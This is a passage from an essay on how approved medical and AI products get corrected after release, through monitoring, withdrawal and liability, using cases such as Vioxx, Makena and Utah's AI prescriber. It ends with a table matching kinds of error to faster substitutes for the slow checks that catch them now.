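The regulator would also need a record of every run, or an analysis plan fixed in advance, to stop a company from submitting only its most favorable run.

### Correction after approval

A regulator can also approve a product sooner and correct its faults later. This approach relies on monitoring, the power to withdraw the product and companies' fear of being sued, which work at very different speeds.

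#### Monitoring

Monitoring detects harm fastest when the harm is unusual. The Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine went into use in the United States at the beginning of March 2021. Six weeks later, the authorities paused it after six women had developed an unusual combination of blood clots in the brain and low platelet counts. By then Americans had received nearly seven million doses. About 22,000 people had received the vaccine in its main trial. At the rate first observed, a group that size had about a 2% chance of including at least one such case.

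The painkiller Vioxx did much more damage before its maker, Merck, withdrew it, because heart attacks are common and extra ones are hard to notice. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among people taking it than among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen, but Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. Doctors' reports didn't settle the question, so patients had to wait for another slow trial, this time with a placebo group. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after that trial confirmed the risk. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

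These two cases are extremes. In Downing's sample of drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, the first serious safety action came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) examined 462 medicines that regulators or companies had withdrawn because of side effects. The median time from the first report of harm to the first withdrawal was six years, and it had not consistently shortened over the decades.

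Part of the problem is that doctors report so few adverse reactions. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% went unreported. AI could help by searching medical records for patterns that nobody reported, though a slight rise in a common illness would still be hard to find.

#### Withdrawal

Once evidence of a fault exists, somebody has to act on it. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found in 2019 that it didn't help. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing it in October 2020, the company objected, and the agency withdrew it in April 2023. Women therefore had access to an apparently ineffective drug for four years after the larger trial.

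The 2022 law shortened the withdrawal procedure. The FDA took about seven months from proposal to withdrawal for the cancer drug Pepaxto, the first to go through it. That is a large improvement, but a fast procedure doesn't help until a trial has produced a result, and companies have little reason to hurry a trial that might end their sales.

Digital products are easier to recall than physical ones. Utah could switch off an AI prescriber in a day, whereas a drug may be in millions of medicine cabinets, and a mine can't easily be removed once it is built. No recall undoes harm that has already happened.

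#### Liability

Lawsuits are even slower. Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the Vioxx claims in 2007, three years after withdrawing the drug. Studdert and colleagues (2006) found that American malpractice claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution. Most injured patients never sue. Localio and colleagues (1991) compared hospital records with legal claims in New York and found that only eight of the 280 patients they judged to have been injured by negligence had filed a claim.

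Liability is therefore a poor way to detect errors, but it might still prevent some, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to test its product before release. This works only if the company can't exclude its liability by contract. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits Nolla's terms of service from excluding its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output.

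The draft Utah law would go further for AI that acts before a clinician reviews its output. Anyone who controls such a system, including its developer, could face a malpractice suit as a health care provider, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. This would put pressure on the people best placed to find a fault that every copy of a model shares. But it might not deter a start-up with too little money to pay the damages.

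Liability can also distort the checks. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when the radiologist had overruled an AI that flagged the bleed. Doctors who know this have a reason to follow the AI even when they think it is wrong, which would undermine the purpose of having them review it. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms lowered the figure to 48.8%, so courts could reduce the problem by letting jurors hear how often the AI is wrong.

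### Matching the substitute to the error

The table includes some remedies from earlier sections, because for several kinds of error they are better than anything described here.

| Kind of error | Slow step that catches it now | Best substitute | Evidence for the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid step in a mathematical proof | Months or years of refereeing | Machine-checked proof, with experts reading the statement | Strong: several independent checkers accepted the Riemann proof within a day or so |
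| Crash or memory fault in software | Years of testing and use | Machine-checked proof | Strong for the code and inputs that the proofs cover |
| Wrong number or faulty argument in a paper | Peer review | AI reviewers alongside people | Good in tests with planted errors; weaker for omissions |
| Flood of weak papers | Editors and reviewers working through a queue | Submission fees or quotas | Theoretical models only |
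| Invented patient data | Readers' suspicions, then an investigation | Routine access to raw records | Good at one journal, but AI may produce better fakes |
| Hazard that an environmental review overlooked | Public comment, then the courts | AI search of the file, plus a short comment period | Almost none for the AI search; one good example for the comment period |
| Frequent, quickly visible mistakes by an AI prescriber | A doctor approving each prescription | Staged release | Sound arithmetic, but few results so far |
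| Wrong dose or predictable toxicity | Animal tests and early trials | Simulation validated for that decision | Good in a few well-understood areas, such as blood sugar |
| Vaccine that doesn't protect | Field trial | Challenge trial, if the infection is treatable | Good for screening out failures, weaker for approval |
| Drug that doesn't help patients | Phase 3 trial | None in general; a surrogate endpoint for some diseases | Mixed, even for cancer drugs |
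| Rare and striking side effect | Doctors' reports after approval | Faster monitoring of medical records | Reports alone took six weeks in the best case; little evidence that records would be faster |
| Small rise in a common illness | Very large trials, often after approval | None yet | Vioxx stayed on sale for more than five years |
| Harm that takes years to develop | Long follow-up | None | – |
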